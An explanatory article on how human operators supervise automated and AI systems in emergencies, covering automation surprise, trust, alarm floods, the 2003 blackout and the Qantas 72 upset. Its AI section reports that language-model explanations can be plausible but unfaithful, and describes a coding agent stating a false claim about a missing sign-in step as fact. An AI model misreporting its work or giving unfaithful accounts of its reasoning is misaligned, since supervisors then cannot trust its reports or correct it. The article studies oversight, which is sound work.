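# Supervising AI and automated systems in emergencies: surprise, trust, explanation and the decision to override

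## What supervising an automated system in an emergency involves

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person, called the operator, sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe the activity as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. An airline pilot does this for much of a flight with the autopilot on. Other operators include the controller of a chemical plant, the remote assistant who answers queries from self-driving taxis, and the engineer who lets an AI agent edit a company's software. The job is hardest when the machine does something unexpected, for no reason the operator can see, and the operator has only seconds or minutes to act.

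### Watching a machine do the work

A technician who heats an industrial oven by hand reads the thermometer, compares the reading with the temperature the job needs, and turns a dial. Schrills and Franke (2026) use this example in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* to point out that an automatic controller runs the same loop, sensing the temperature, comparing it with a target and adjusting the heaters. The technician then no longer operates the oven directly, which Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, treat as the defining feature of supervisory control. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* likens the arrangement to working through a talented assistant. The comparison is useful because it shows that the operator's effort goes into working out, before stepping in, what state the system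 is in and whether the assistant needs any help at all.

Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. In an emergency, the supervisor mainly monitors, diagnoses and intervenes, but how well they do this depends a good deal on planning and learning done months earlier.

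Automated systems differ in how much they leave the operator to do. The machine's share of the work is called the degree of automation, and it rises as the machine goes from gathering information to advising, deciding and acting. A hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's pulse drops has a much lower degree of automation than a pump that detects the drop and changes the drug dose.

### Bainbridge's ironies

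*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic paper on how this arrangement affects people, is mainly about process plants. It argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator gets the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which nobody chose with a person in mind. These tasks are monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, either taking over or calling someone who can.

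Operators need manual control skills to take over from an automated system, and these skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a novice again. The swings also make faults harder to diagnose, because the operator cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators tend to take over when something is wrong with the process, so they need more skill and less other work than usual, but are likely to have neither.

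Operators' knowledge also fades without use. They come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching alone is not enough. On this view, the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need a current sense of what the process is doing and is about to do. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to develop it, but someone who must take over at once from an automatic system has to act without it.

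Bainbridge thought that operators could not simply watch more closely. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so alarms have to monitor it, and someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check a fast computer's decisions in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the human judgement that the computer was meant to improve on. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control.

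How to deal with this depends on how quickly the failure unfolds. If it takes only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. Where nobody can provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant. In slower failures, operators can use responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they come without thought, which gives them time to think. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on training.

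The paper is mostly argument. It draws on studies of vigilance and process control, but the reasoning that connects them is Bainbridge's own. The argument is strongest where interventions are rare, because operators who deal with alarms all day get practice from doing so. Still, very little of the reasoning depends on the technology of 1983.

### Surprise, trust and the words for them

An operator is out of the loop when they have lost awareness or skill because the machine has been doing the work. An example is a pilot who takes the controls after hours on autopilot and first has to find out how fast the aircraft is flying.

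The operator brings a mental model of the system, which is an understanding of what it does, how and why. This model can be wrong in small ways that matter, as when a driver assumes that cruise control will brake for a parked lorry but it responds only to moving traffic. Modes are a common source of such mistakes. A mode is a state of the system that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. Typing 70 into a plant controller, for example, might set a temperature in one mode and a valve opening in another. Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that this flexibility requires the supervisor to know more about the system and keep track of which mode it is in.

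When the operator's mental model does not match how the machine works, the result may be an automation surprise, in which the system does something unexpected or fails to do something expected. For example, an aircraft may fly past the point where the crew thought it would start to descend. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) drew on simulator studies, incident reports and conversations with pilots. It found that surprises were most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews generally discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, by which time it may be too late to recover.

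Automation surprises are fairly common but rarely harmful. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a survey of 200 airline pilots, estimates that pilots have about three a year each. Nine in ten led to no undesired aircraft state, and only one respondent reported aircraft damage. The estimate leaves out mismatches that pilots didn't notice.

Whether an operator intervenes depends partly on trust, which people tend to confuse with reliance in everyday speech. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, so a pilot may trust the autopilot completely and still fly by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

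Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do in the present situation. A driver who trusts automatic lane-keeping as much when snow hides the lane markings as on a clear road is badly calibrated in the snow. Lee and See call this overtrust. The opposite error, distrust, is trusting a system less than its abilities warrant.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what the automation misses, despite contrary evidence. For example, a pharmacist might fill the dose a computer suggests even though the patient's chart rules it out. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found this bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

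### What an emergency adds

All of this can happen when the operator has time to sort it out, but in an emergency the operator has to act on whatever is known at that moment. A needless shutdown can be expensive, and waiting too long to shut down can be fatal. Sensors and displays may be wrong or not working, sometimes because of the fault the operator is trying to find.

Several problems also occur at once, each needing the operator's attention. Woods and Sarter describe an escalation principle, by which people need to monitor, pay attention and communicate more as trouble in the underlying process grows or its pace increases. A screen that is awkward to use is a minor nuisance on a normal day, but in an emergency it adds work when the operator is already busiest.

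Many accidents do not start as emergencies. In the pattern Woods and Sarter call "going sour", a minor, recoverable event becomes serious through a series of small misreadings and miscommunications between people and machines. Afterwards, reviewers who know the outcome ask how anyone could have missed the crucial reading. Woods and Sarter treat that reaction as a sign of the pattern rather than evidence that the crew was careless, and they blame poor coordination between people and technology.

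### One fault in a chemical plant

The operator's tasks, in their natural order, are to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, judge how far to trust the machine, decide whether to override it, take control, and communicate with others. An invented example of a fault shows how these tasks fit together.

A reactor makes resin through a reaction that gives off heat. An automatic controller holds it at 80 °C by adjusting a cooling-water valve. One night the cooling pump begins to wear out. Less water flows, so the controller opens the valve wider, from 40 per cent at midnight to 95 per cent by three o'clock. The temperature on the main display stays at 80 °C throughout.

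The operator could now notice the trouble from the valve, but has no particular reason to look at it. At ten past three the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb. An alarm sounds at 84 °C, and two more follow within a minute. To diagnose the fault, the operator has to distinguish between a bad thermometer, a bad controller, too much feed and too little water, which look much alike on the screen. A second thermometer gives the same reading as the first, and the flow meter shows that the water is low.

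The controller, then, is working as its engineers intended. The operator still has to decide how far to trust it, because even a working controller can't hold the temperature when there is no more cooling available. An advice panel suggests cutting the feed by a tenth, but the operator discounts this because its calculation is based on normal water flow.

The operator then has to decide whether to override the automatic feed. Stopping it will spoil the batch, but waiting risks a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the reaction makes more heat. After the operator stops the feed, material already in the reactor goes on reacting and the temperature keeps rising for some minutes. The operator still has to work out whether this is the expected delay or a sign that stopping the feed was not enough.

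Meanwhile the operator radios a technician to look at the pump and phones the neighbouring unit, which draws on the same water main. The neighbour's flow is normal, which points to the pump, so the last task on the list has improved the diagnosis. The tasks often overlap and repeat like this, and a delay in one leaves less time for the others. An operator who had spotted the valve at one in the morning would have had two hours for everything else.

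### From fixed rules to learned behaviour

The controller in that plant follows rules that an engineer wrote, and an operator with enough time could look them up. Schrills and Franke contrast such automation, built for well-specified tasks, with AI systems that learn from data how to process information, may adapt to different users, and can produce different outputs from one run to the next. No manual specifies everything such a system will do, because nobody wrote its behaviour down. Operators have to build their mental model of it largely from experience, and an emergency may well fall outside that experience.

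Schrills and Franke nonetheless see an old problem that has become more acute. A heating system run by a neural network leaves people unsure when the heat will come on, as many earlier controllers did. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), the engineer Mica Endsley similarly argues that Bainbridge's warnings still hold and that AI adds new difficulties in understanding the system and its limits. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, place more emphasis on what is new, including systems that act on their own over many steps and models whose effectiveness changes over time. They measure oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn against arrangements that give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

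Unlike valve controllers, AI systems can also explain themselves in fluent prose, but the reason they give may not be the real cause of what they did. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which irrelevant changes, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, often altered language models' answers. The models' written reasoning sounded logical but left out the actual cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) identifies misplaced trust as the main danger, particularly when the stakes are high.

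Such explanations can be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour. But about 7 per cent of explanations from frontier models, and about 15 per cent from two small models, were highly misleading, meaning that they caused every predictor model to get the answer wrong. A hurried person may do worse than the predictor models did. An explanation is worth reading in an emergency if there is time, but an operator who acts on it also needs some other check.

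AI agents add the problem of speed. An agent can run a command, edit a file and call another program while a person is still reading about the first step. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later the agent reported that a sign-in step for a package installer was missing, although source code already inspected in the session showed that step. After the failed read, a supervisor could have taken control, checked later claims more carefully or let the agent carry on. A supervisor who let it carry on would then have seen the false claim about the sign-in step stated as fact.

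Catching that error requires knowing the code, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to this kind of knowledge. Emerging evidence links sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less skill at recognising abnormalities, and newcomers may never build the expertise. Experts also over-rely on AI, especially when working slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language.

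## Noticing that the machine is behaving wrongly

Operators may learn of a problem from an alarm, an odd reading, unexpected behaviour by the machine or a phone call. A reading often gives the earliest warning because it starts to drift before it crosses an alarm limit. The cooling valve in the resin plant had been opening for three hours before the first alarm. But to catch a drift, the operator has to look at the right display and know roughly what it should show.

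### Failures with and without a warning

Some failures trigger an alert, such as the tone that sounds when an autopilot disconnects. The pilot may be poorly placed to take over, but knows that it is necessary. In a silent failure, the system stops working or works wrongly without any signal. For example, a reactor's thermometer may stick at 80 °C while the reactor heats up.

The danger of a silent failure depends on how much time it leaves to respond. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, an experiment on simulated driving, classifies failures of automated steering by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. A gentle drift gives the driver more time to react but is harder to notice at first.

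*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, distinguishes two ways an advisory system can fail silently, which are giving incorrect advice and failing to give advice. An operator can check a wrong recommendation against the raw data, but when a warning is missing, there is nothing on the screen to question.

An automation surprise can also look just like a silent failure even when the machine is working correctly. For example, an aircraft might level off early because of an altitude limit that the pilot entered an hour earlier and forgot. An operator who assumes a fault may then override a machine that is working correctly.

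### Why people look less often at a system that works

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of complacency and automation bias explains complacency by how people divide their attention between tasks, not by laziness, as the word suggests. A manual task goes wrong soon after the operator neglects it, while an automated task usually carries on, so a busy operator takes attention away from the automated one. Each check that finds nothing wrong makes the next seem less worthwhile. Rarer checks also turn up fewer small errors, so the operator sees little reason to check more often. By the time of the first failure, the operator may hardly be checking at all.

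Suppose a fault starts at a random moment and becomes dangerous five minutes later. An operator who looks at the display every four minutes will always see the fault in time, but one who looks every twenty minutes has only a one in four chance of doing so.

Still, it makes sense to look less often at something that rarely changes. Whether twenty minutes is too long depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. An operator who has never seen the system fail has little basis for judging either. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people working with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years of continuous operation, so most operators will never see such a failure.

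Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the classic experiment on this in 1993. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The volunteers had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Those with the constant system caught about 33 per cent of the missed malfunctions, compared with 82 per cent for those with the variable one. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, volunteers detected failures well even with constant reliability, which fits the attention account. However, the automation failed far more often than an airliner's would, so the percentages do not carry over to real cockpits.

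Findings from driving studies are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), who pooled 41 studies of partly automated driving with 1,482 participants, report that in some earlier studies drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, while other studies did not find this.

People can also look straight at a problem without noticing it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment in which radiologists searched a chest scan for lung nodules. The experimenters had added a matchbox-sized gorilla to the scan, and 83 per cent of the radiologists failed to report it, although many had looked directly at it. An operator who checks a display for one kind of fault may similarly miss another.

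Shin found that AI models do something similar. Four models read 64 invented radiology reports, each describing a nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. When Shin asked for all significant findings, the models almost always mentioned the life-threatening one. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the best of the four mentioned the life-threatening finding in 53 per cent of cases and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in only 8 per cent. The effect varied widely between models, and one flagship model in the wider study showed little of it. Still, an operator who relies on an AI model to watch for specified faults may not be told about a fault that nobody specified.

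### Does more automation make failures harder to catch?

If people stop watching the work a machine does, they should miss more of its errors when it does more of the work. The main evidence for this is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised and defended in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call the pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

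Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how well the rankings agreed. They used Kendall's tau, which is +1 when more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 when it always goes with a lower one, and 0 when there is no consistent relation.

More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It was also associated with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29), although four of the eleven experiments that measured awareness found no effect and two found an improvement.

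The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose what to do. In those experiments, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A person who still has to choose an action needs to follow the situation, which would explain the difference. But the researchers picked out these experiments after the main analysis, and six is too few for the exact figure to mean much.

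*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 204 students doing simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the automation only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions failed on 6 of 30 conflicts, while the screen still showed the automation as active. As the lumberjack effect predicts, students with the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster.

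But simpler automation can also be more dangerous. In a similar task with 192 participants, the automation failed only once. The share of people who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher when the highlighting failed than when the automatic resolver failed. Participants seem to have used the highlights to decide where to look, so they had no reason to look at a pair that was not highlighted. Compared with people who had only the resolver, participants who had both aids noticed the problem 23.6 seconds sooner when only the resolver failed, but missed the conflict more often when both aids failed.

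These results fit the attention account better than the simple rule that more automation is worse. A low degree of automation does not protect an operator if the search is automated. The number of failures may also matter, because students who encountered six had a chance to learn that the highlighting was unreliable.

Most of the participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were also students. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that such experiments cannot support conclusions about complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the lumberjack effect with professional crews in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. The crews followed procedures with varying amounts of computer help. More help did not make them worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness on the researchers' measure.

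Wickens and colleagues replied that the failures were in the plant, such as a valve that did not close, while the computer help kept working. They also objected that the study had few crews, did not measure routine performance, and tested awareness by asking crews which readings mattered rather than what the readings were. They added that the crews did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

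The first objection seems decisive because good computer help should make a plant fault easier to handle, and the study does not show what happens when the help itself goes wrong.

 The doubts about student volunteers also stand, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open for real workplaces.

### What false alarms do to a good detector

An alarm can direct attention to a fault that nobody was looking for, but only if people respond to it. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare.

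Suppose a detector runs a million checks, and one in every 1,000 has a fault present. The detector catches 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. It therefore catches 990 of the 1,000 faults and raises 9,990 false alarms in the other 999,000 checks. Of its 10,980 alarms, about 9 per cent are true.

In laboratory experiments, many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. Since 9 per cent of the alarms here are true, an operator who did this, choosing at random, would answer only 9 per cent of them. The detector would catch 990 of every 1,000 faults, but the operator would respond to only about 89 of those. Real operators should do better, because they can use other readings to guess which alarms are true.

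Ignoring an alarm is not always a mistake. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a formula for when a computer-security alert is worth investigating. The chance that it is true should be at least

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a needless investigation, the threshold for investigating is 1/11, or 9.09 per cent. The alarms in the example are true 9.02 per cent of the time, so they fall just short. If a miss does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold drops to about 1 per cent and the operator should answer every alarm. In an emergency, though, answering an alarm takes time away from other tasks, which makes a false alarm more harmful.

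Engineers can make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it will then usually miss more faults. In the example, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent without losing any detections would make about half the alarms true.

### Alarm floods

True alarms can also overwhelm an operator. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191 recommend similar limits for process plants. An average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and about two in ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood, and recommends that floods take up less than 1 per cent of the time. These limits are rules of thumb, since some alarms take seconds to deal with and others take half an hour.

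The cause of an alarm flood is hard to find because one fault sets off many alarms. If one unit in a plant loses cooling water, alarms may follow for its temperature, pressure and level, and then for other units that depend on it. The alarms appear in the order in which readings cross their limits, which need not be the order of cause and effect. A slow leak may trigger its own alarm only after its consequences have triggered several others. Later alarms may then push the leak alarm off the screen, and an operator who is silencing alarms to get some quiet may never read it.

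At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before an explosion, or one every two to three seconds. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. The plant had 2,040 alarms, and its designers had given 87 per cent of them high priority, so the priorities did little to help the operators find the important ones.

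### The blackout of August 2003

An alarm system that fails silently can do as much harm as a noisy one. On 14 August 2003, at about 14:14 by BTW Media's chronology, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. According to IT World Canada, the software normally alerted operators to events on the grid with visual and audible signals. The operators did not realise it had stopped.

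The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes what happened after FirstEnergy's alarms failed. At 14:27 a high-voltage line disconnected and reconnected itself. A neighbouring company, AEP, reported this to FirstEnergy, but the operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant and did not look into why it differed from FirstEnergy's own information. FirstEnergy's IT staff began working on the servers at 14:54 and finished restarting the main one at 15:08. Investigators found no sign that they told the control room, and the IT staff did not know that the alarms had failed.

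At 15:05 a FirstEnergy line touched an overgrown tree and shut down while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. The remaining lines had to carry more power, and a second hit a tree at 15:32 and a third at 15:41. During the afternoon, a nuclear plant, another FirstEnergy control centre and two grid coordinators all phoned with questions or warnings, but the operators did not work out from these calls what was wrong. At 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms failed, an operator told the IT staff about the problem.

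The regional coordinator, MISO, could not make up for this. When the first line failed, MISO's screens showed that some circuit breakers had changed state, but its software did not yet translate this into a lost line. MISO learned of the failure when it reviewed the records that evening.

The blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American body for grid reliability, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a root cause and blames the decisions of people and organisations, including the failure to cut back trees. But the failed alarms help explain why the operators took so little notice of the phone calls. Their screens showed no trouble, and they did not know that the screens were no longer reliable.

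### Remedies and what they cost

Better alarm priorities help most when many alarms go off at once. Engineers rank each alarm by how bad the consequences would be and how quickly the operator must act, and ISA-18.2 suggests giving only about 5 per cent the highest priority. They can also suppress alarms that merely follow from another alarm. At fifteen minutes per alarm, a review of 2,040 alarms would take 510 hours, and engineers have to revisit it when the plant changes. If they rank or suppress an alarm wrongly, they may hide the one that matters. Priorities also don't help if the alarm system itself has failed.

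The operator needs a health signal to notice that an alarm system has stopped working. A program can send a test message through the system every minute, and a device can sound if the message does not arrive. This costs little and would suit a failure like FirstEnergy's. The device has to run on separate equipment, or the same fault may disable both. It will also give some false alarms, and it cannot detect a stuck thermometer, because the test message still arrives when a reading is wrong.

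Without a health signal, operators can still learn something from silence. If alarms arrive independently at an average of six an hour, the chance of an hour with none is about 0.25 per cent, so the operator should suspect the alarm system. At an average of one alarm every two hours, the chance is about 61 per cent, and a silent hour is very weak evidence of a fault. Reducing routine alarms therefore makes a health signal more important.

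Independent displays can catch a wrong reading. In the earlier example, suppose a second detector is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently. When both sound, the chance of a real fault rises from 9 per cent to about 91 per cent. However, a second display requires extra equipment, gives operators more screens to watch and takes up their time when they have to work out which display is right. Requiring both detectors to sound before acting would also raise the share of missed faults from 1 to about 2 per cent. The second display doesn't help if both take their data from the same broken sensor.

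Scheduled checks make the operator look even when nothing seems wrong. They need no new equipment but use up attention. Checking six displays for 20 seconds each, every five minutes, would take 40 per cent of an operator's time. People also start copying down numbers without thinking about them, as Bainbridge warned. Having them compare each reading with an earlier one may help. In the resin plant, comparing the valve's position every hour would have shown that it was opening steadily while the temperature still read 80 °C.

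## Working out what the machine is doing and why

An operator at the resin plant who compares the valve's position from hour to hour will see that something is wrong, but not what is causing it. The pump may be wearing out, the valve may be sticking, or the reactor may be taking in more feed than usual. The operator has to learn enough to choose the next action, often while alarms are sounding and the fault is getting worse.

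### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise have different causes, though people often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a reflex triggered by something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reflex typically occurs within a tenth of a second and includes a blink, a grimace and raised shoulders. If the threat continues, a stress response follows, with faster heartbeat and breathing.

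Surprise is the reaction to something that does not fit a person's mental model, and it can happen without any noise. A pilot who expects lightning in a thunderstorm may still be startled by a strike. A fuel gauge that reads higher than it did an hour ago should surprise any pilot without startling them. Pilots mention surprise far more often than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites an analysis of American incident reports from 1994 to 2013 that found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle.

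To compare the effects of the two, Chen and colleagues had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios alone in a moving simulator. Six of the scenarios included an unusual event, such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a blank main display. As they flew, the pilots listened to a series of digits and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Slower clicks meant they had less attention to spare.

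Pilots' responses were 0.049 seconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, and the researchers found no separate effect of surprise. The amount of work an event created seems to have mattered more than startle or surprise. After the engine failure, which the pilots had to correct with the controls, their responses were on average 0.46 seconds slower than on the runway, and they stayed slower for all 28 seconds measured. After the lightning strike, which the pilots rated the most startling, the average delay was only 0.12 seconds, about the same as in an uneventful take-off.

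The researchers suggest that surprise had no measurable effect because none of the events needed much diagnosis. Sorting digits also measures spare attention rather than skill at diagnosis. Still, the lightning result suggests that the effect of a startle can pass quickly if the operator has nothing urgent to do.

### Changing a wrong idea under stress

Diagnosis often means giving up an explanation that seemed right a minute ago. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2022), in *Keep Calm and Reframe*, describe a 2017 model of how people do this and why stress makes it harder. In the model, a "frame" is a set of expectations, rules and responses that belong together in a particular situation. It directs attention to the readings that matter and gives them meaning.

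Suppose a plant operator sees a high temperature and thinks the thermometer is faulty again, as it was last week. With this frame, the operator treats the reading as unimportant. Then a pressure alarm sounds, which a faulty thermometer cannot explain. In the model, this mismatch causes surprise, which prompts the operator to look for more information and try other frames from experience. An operator who has dealt with an overheating reactor before will probably think of overheating quickly.

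Stress interferes with the search for a working frame. The operator may miss readings that would normally be obvious, or see them without connecting them, and end up with no frame at all. Failing to make sense of the readings adds to the stress, which makes the search harder still. Landman and colleagues call this spiral a "brain stall". Stress can also fix the operator on one idea. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* describes how attention narrows to confirming the wrong frame. The operator in the example might then keep testing the thermometer while the pressure rises.

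In a simulator study, Landman and colleagues had twenty airline pilots practise recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Each pilot then had to recover from one announced stall and one unannounced stall. In the unannounced stall, pilots were less likely to adjust the pitch trim, which helps to hold the nose at the right angle. They concentrated more on levelling the wings, and some set the aircraft rocking from side to side because it was still flying too slowly for the controls to work properly. Even a mild surprise can therefore disrupt a recently practised skill. But the pilots reported no more stress in the unannounced stall than in the announced one, so the study does not test the spiral.

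### Where automation surprises come from

Knowing which explanations are common helps an operator. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the reports that American airline crews filed in 2012 and found 234 in which automation had surprised the pilots. In 73 per cent, the surprise was the way the aircraft moved or was about to move, such as an unexpected turn. In 15 per cent, it was a change in the automatic flight system itself, such as the autopilot disconnecting. The other 12 per cent involved the system's displays and stored data, such as part of a programmed route vanishing. In 64 per cent of all cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed.

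Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. Pilots' mistakes in operating the automation triggered 66 per cent of these, faults in the automatic flight system 16 per cent, and faults in other aircraft systems 8 per cent. Environmental factors, including the weather, triggered most of the rest.

However, 72 per cent of the pilots' mistakes had an outside trigger. In 52 per cent, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in 20 per cent they were dealing with an equipment problem. Typically, a controller changes the route, a pilot enters the change wrongly, and the aircraft later turns away from the course everyone expects.

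These figures suggest that if a machine does something odd soon after someone has reprogrammed it, it is probably carrying out an instruction given by mistake. That first guess is less safe when the machine has been running steadily without anyone touching it. More than half of the surprises happened on the way in to land, when crews reprogram most, and only 13 per cent happened in cruise, where equipment faults made up a larger share. However, pilots choose which events to report, and those who blamed a malfunction rarely said whether mechanics had found one.

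Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, names two main causes of surprise: a poor mental model of the automation and poor information about its current state. A pilot who does not know that a certain mode ignores altitude limits has the first problem. A pilot who knows this but has not noticed that the mode is on has the second, which more training on the mode would not fix.

Trippe and Mauro list what a pilot should know about each mode: what it controls, where it gets its data about the current situation, where it gets its target, and what it will do on reaching the target. The list works just as well for diagnosis. At the resin plant, the controller operates the cooling valve, gets its data from one thermometer, uses a target of 80 °C that someone typed in, and keeps adjusting the valve to stay at that temperature. An operator who goes through the list will see that a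 wrong thermometer reading would make a working controller do the wrong thing.

### A mistaken person or a breakdown in coordination

Investigators who explain a surprise afterwards also have to choose where to look. *Models of Automation Surprise*, the 2017 survey of airline pilots by Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker, contrasts two accounts.

The individual account places the cause in the operator's mind. It holds that the operator trusts the automation too much, checks it too seldom and loses track of what it is doing. Its remedy is to change the operator, mainly through training.

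The distributed account treats the crew and the automation as one system that has to coordinate. A surprise is then a breakdown in that coordination, caused by gaps in the crew's mental model together with weak feedback from the machine. On this account, engineers should redesign the automation and its displays so that operators can form a correct mental model. Crews also need surprise training that gives them practice with ambiguous and conflicting information.

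The survey results favour the distributed account. Of the pilots who described their latest surprise, 89 per cent had noticed it without help from an alarm or a colleague. A system malfunction was blamed by 63 per cent, while only 12 per cent blamed too much trust and 8 per cent a lack of awareness.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because pilots cannot report surprises they never noticed and few people would describe themselves as complacent. The paper also interprets "system malfunction" as mostly meaning that the pilot had misunderstood a working system, since aircraft systems rarely fail. That may well be right, and the paper treats these gaps in knowledge as support for the distributed account. But an airline could also see them as the pilot's own shortcoming and respond with more training.

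The distributed account seems more useful for prevention, regardless of what the survey proves. In the case of the wrongly entered route, the individual account suggests a lesson for the pilot, while the distributed account adds a display that shows where the aircraft will go and fewer late changes from controllers. Trippe and Mauro recommend all three measures. They also found that no single measure would deal with every kind of surprise, which is an argument for using both accounts.

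### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth dived twice without any command from its pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official report, *In-flight upset* (2011), took three years and shows that the crew could have worked out little of the explanation in the air.

The aircraft had three identical units, each with an inertial part that measured position and movement and an air data part that measured quantities such as airspeed and altitude. The units sent data to the pilots' displays and to the flight control computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. One of the air data readings was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle gets too large, the aircraft stalls, so the computers would push the nose down to prevent this.

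At 12:40 local time the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air. The first officer had just left for a break, and the second officer was sitting beside the captain. Unit 1 then began sending bursts of false values, probably because it was labelling the value of one measurement as another. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the captain took the controls.

Caution messages began to fill the central display within five seconds. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded in short bursts, although an aircraft is not normally too slow and too fast at once. The airspeed and altitude on the captain's screen jumped about, while those on the other pilot's screen and the standby instruments stayed steady. The captain decided not to rely on his screen and flew by the other instruments. He tried the second autopilot, but switched it off after 15 seconds because the procedure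 for unreliable airspeed required it. He also asked the second officer to call the first officer back to help.

The crew had therefore found the source of the bad data within two minutes, but they had no reason to think that this data could move the aircraft. One message reported a fault in the inertial part of unit 1, but none reported the actual fault, which was in the unit's air data part.

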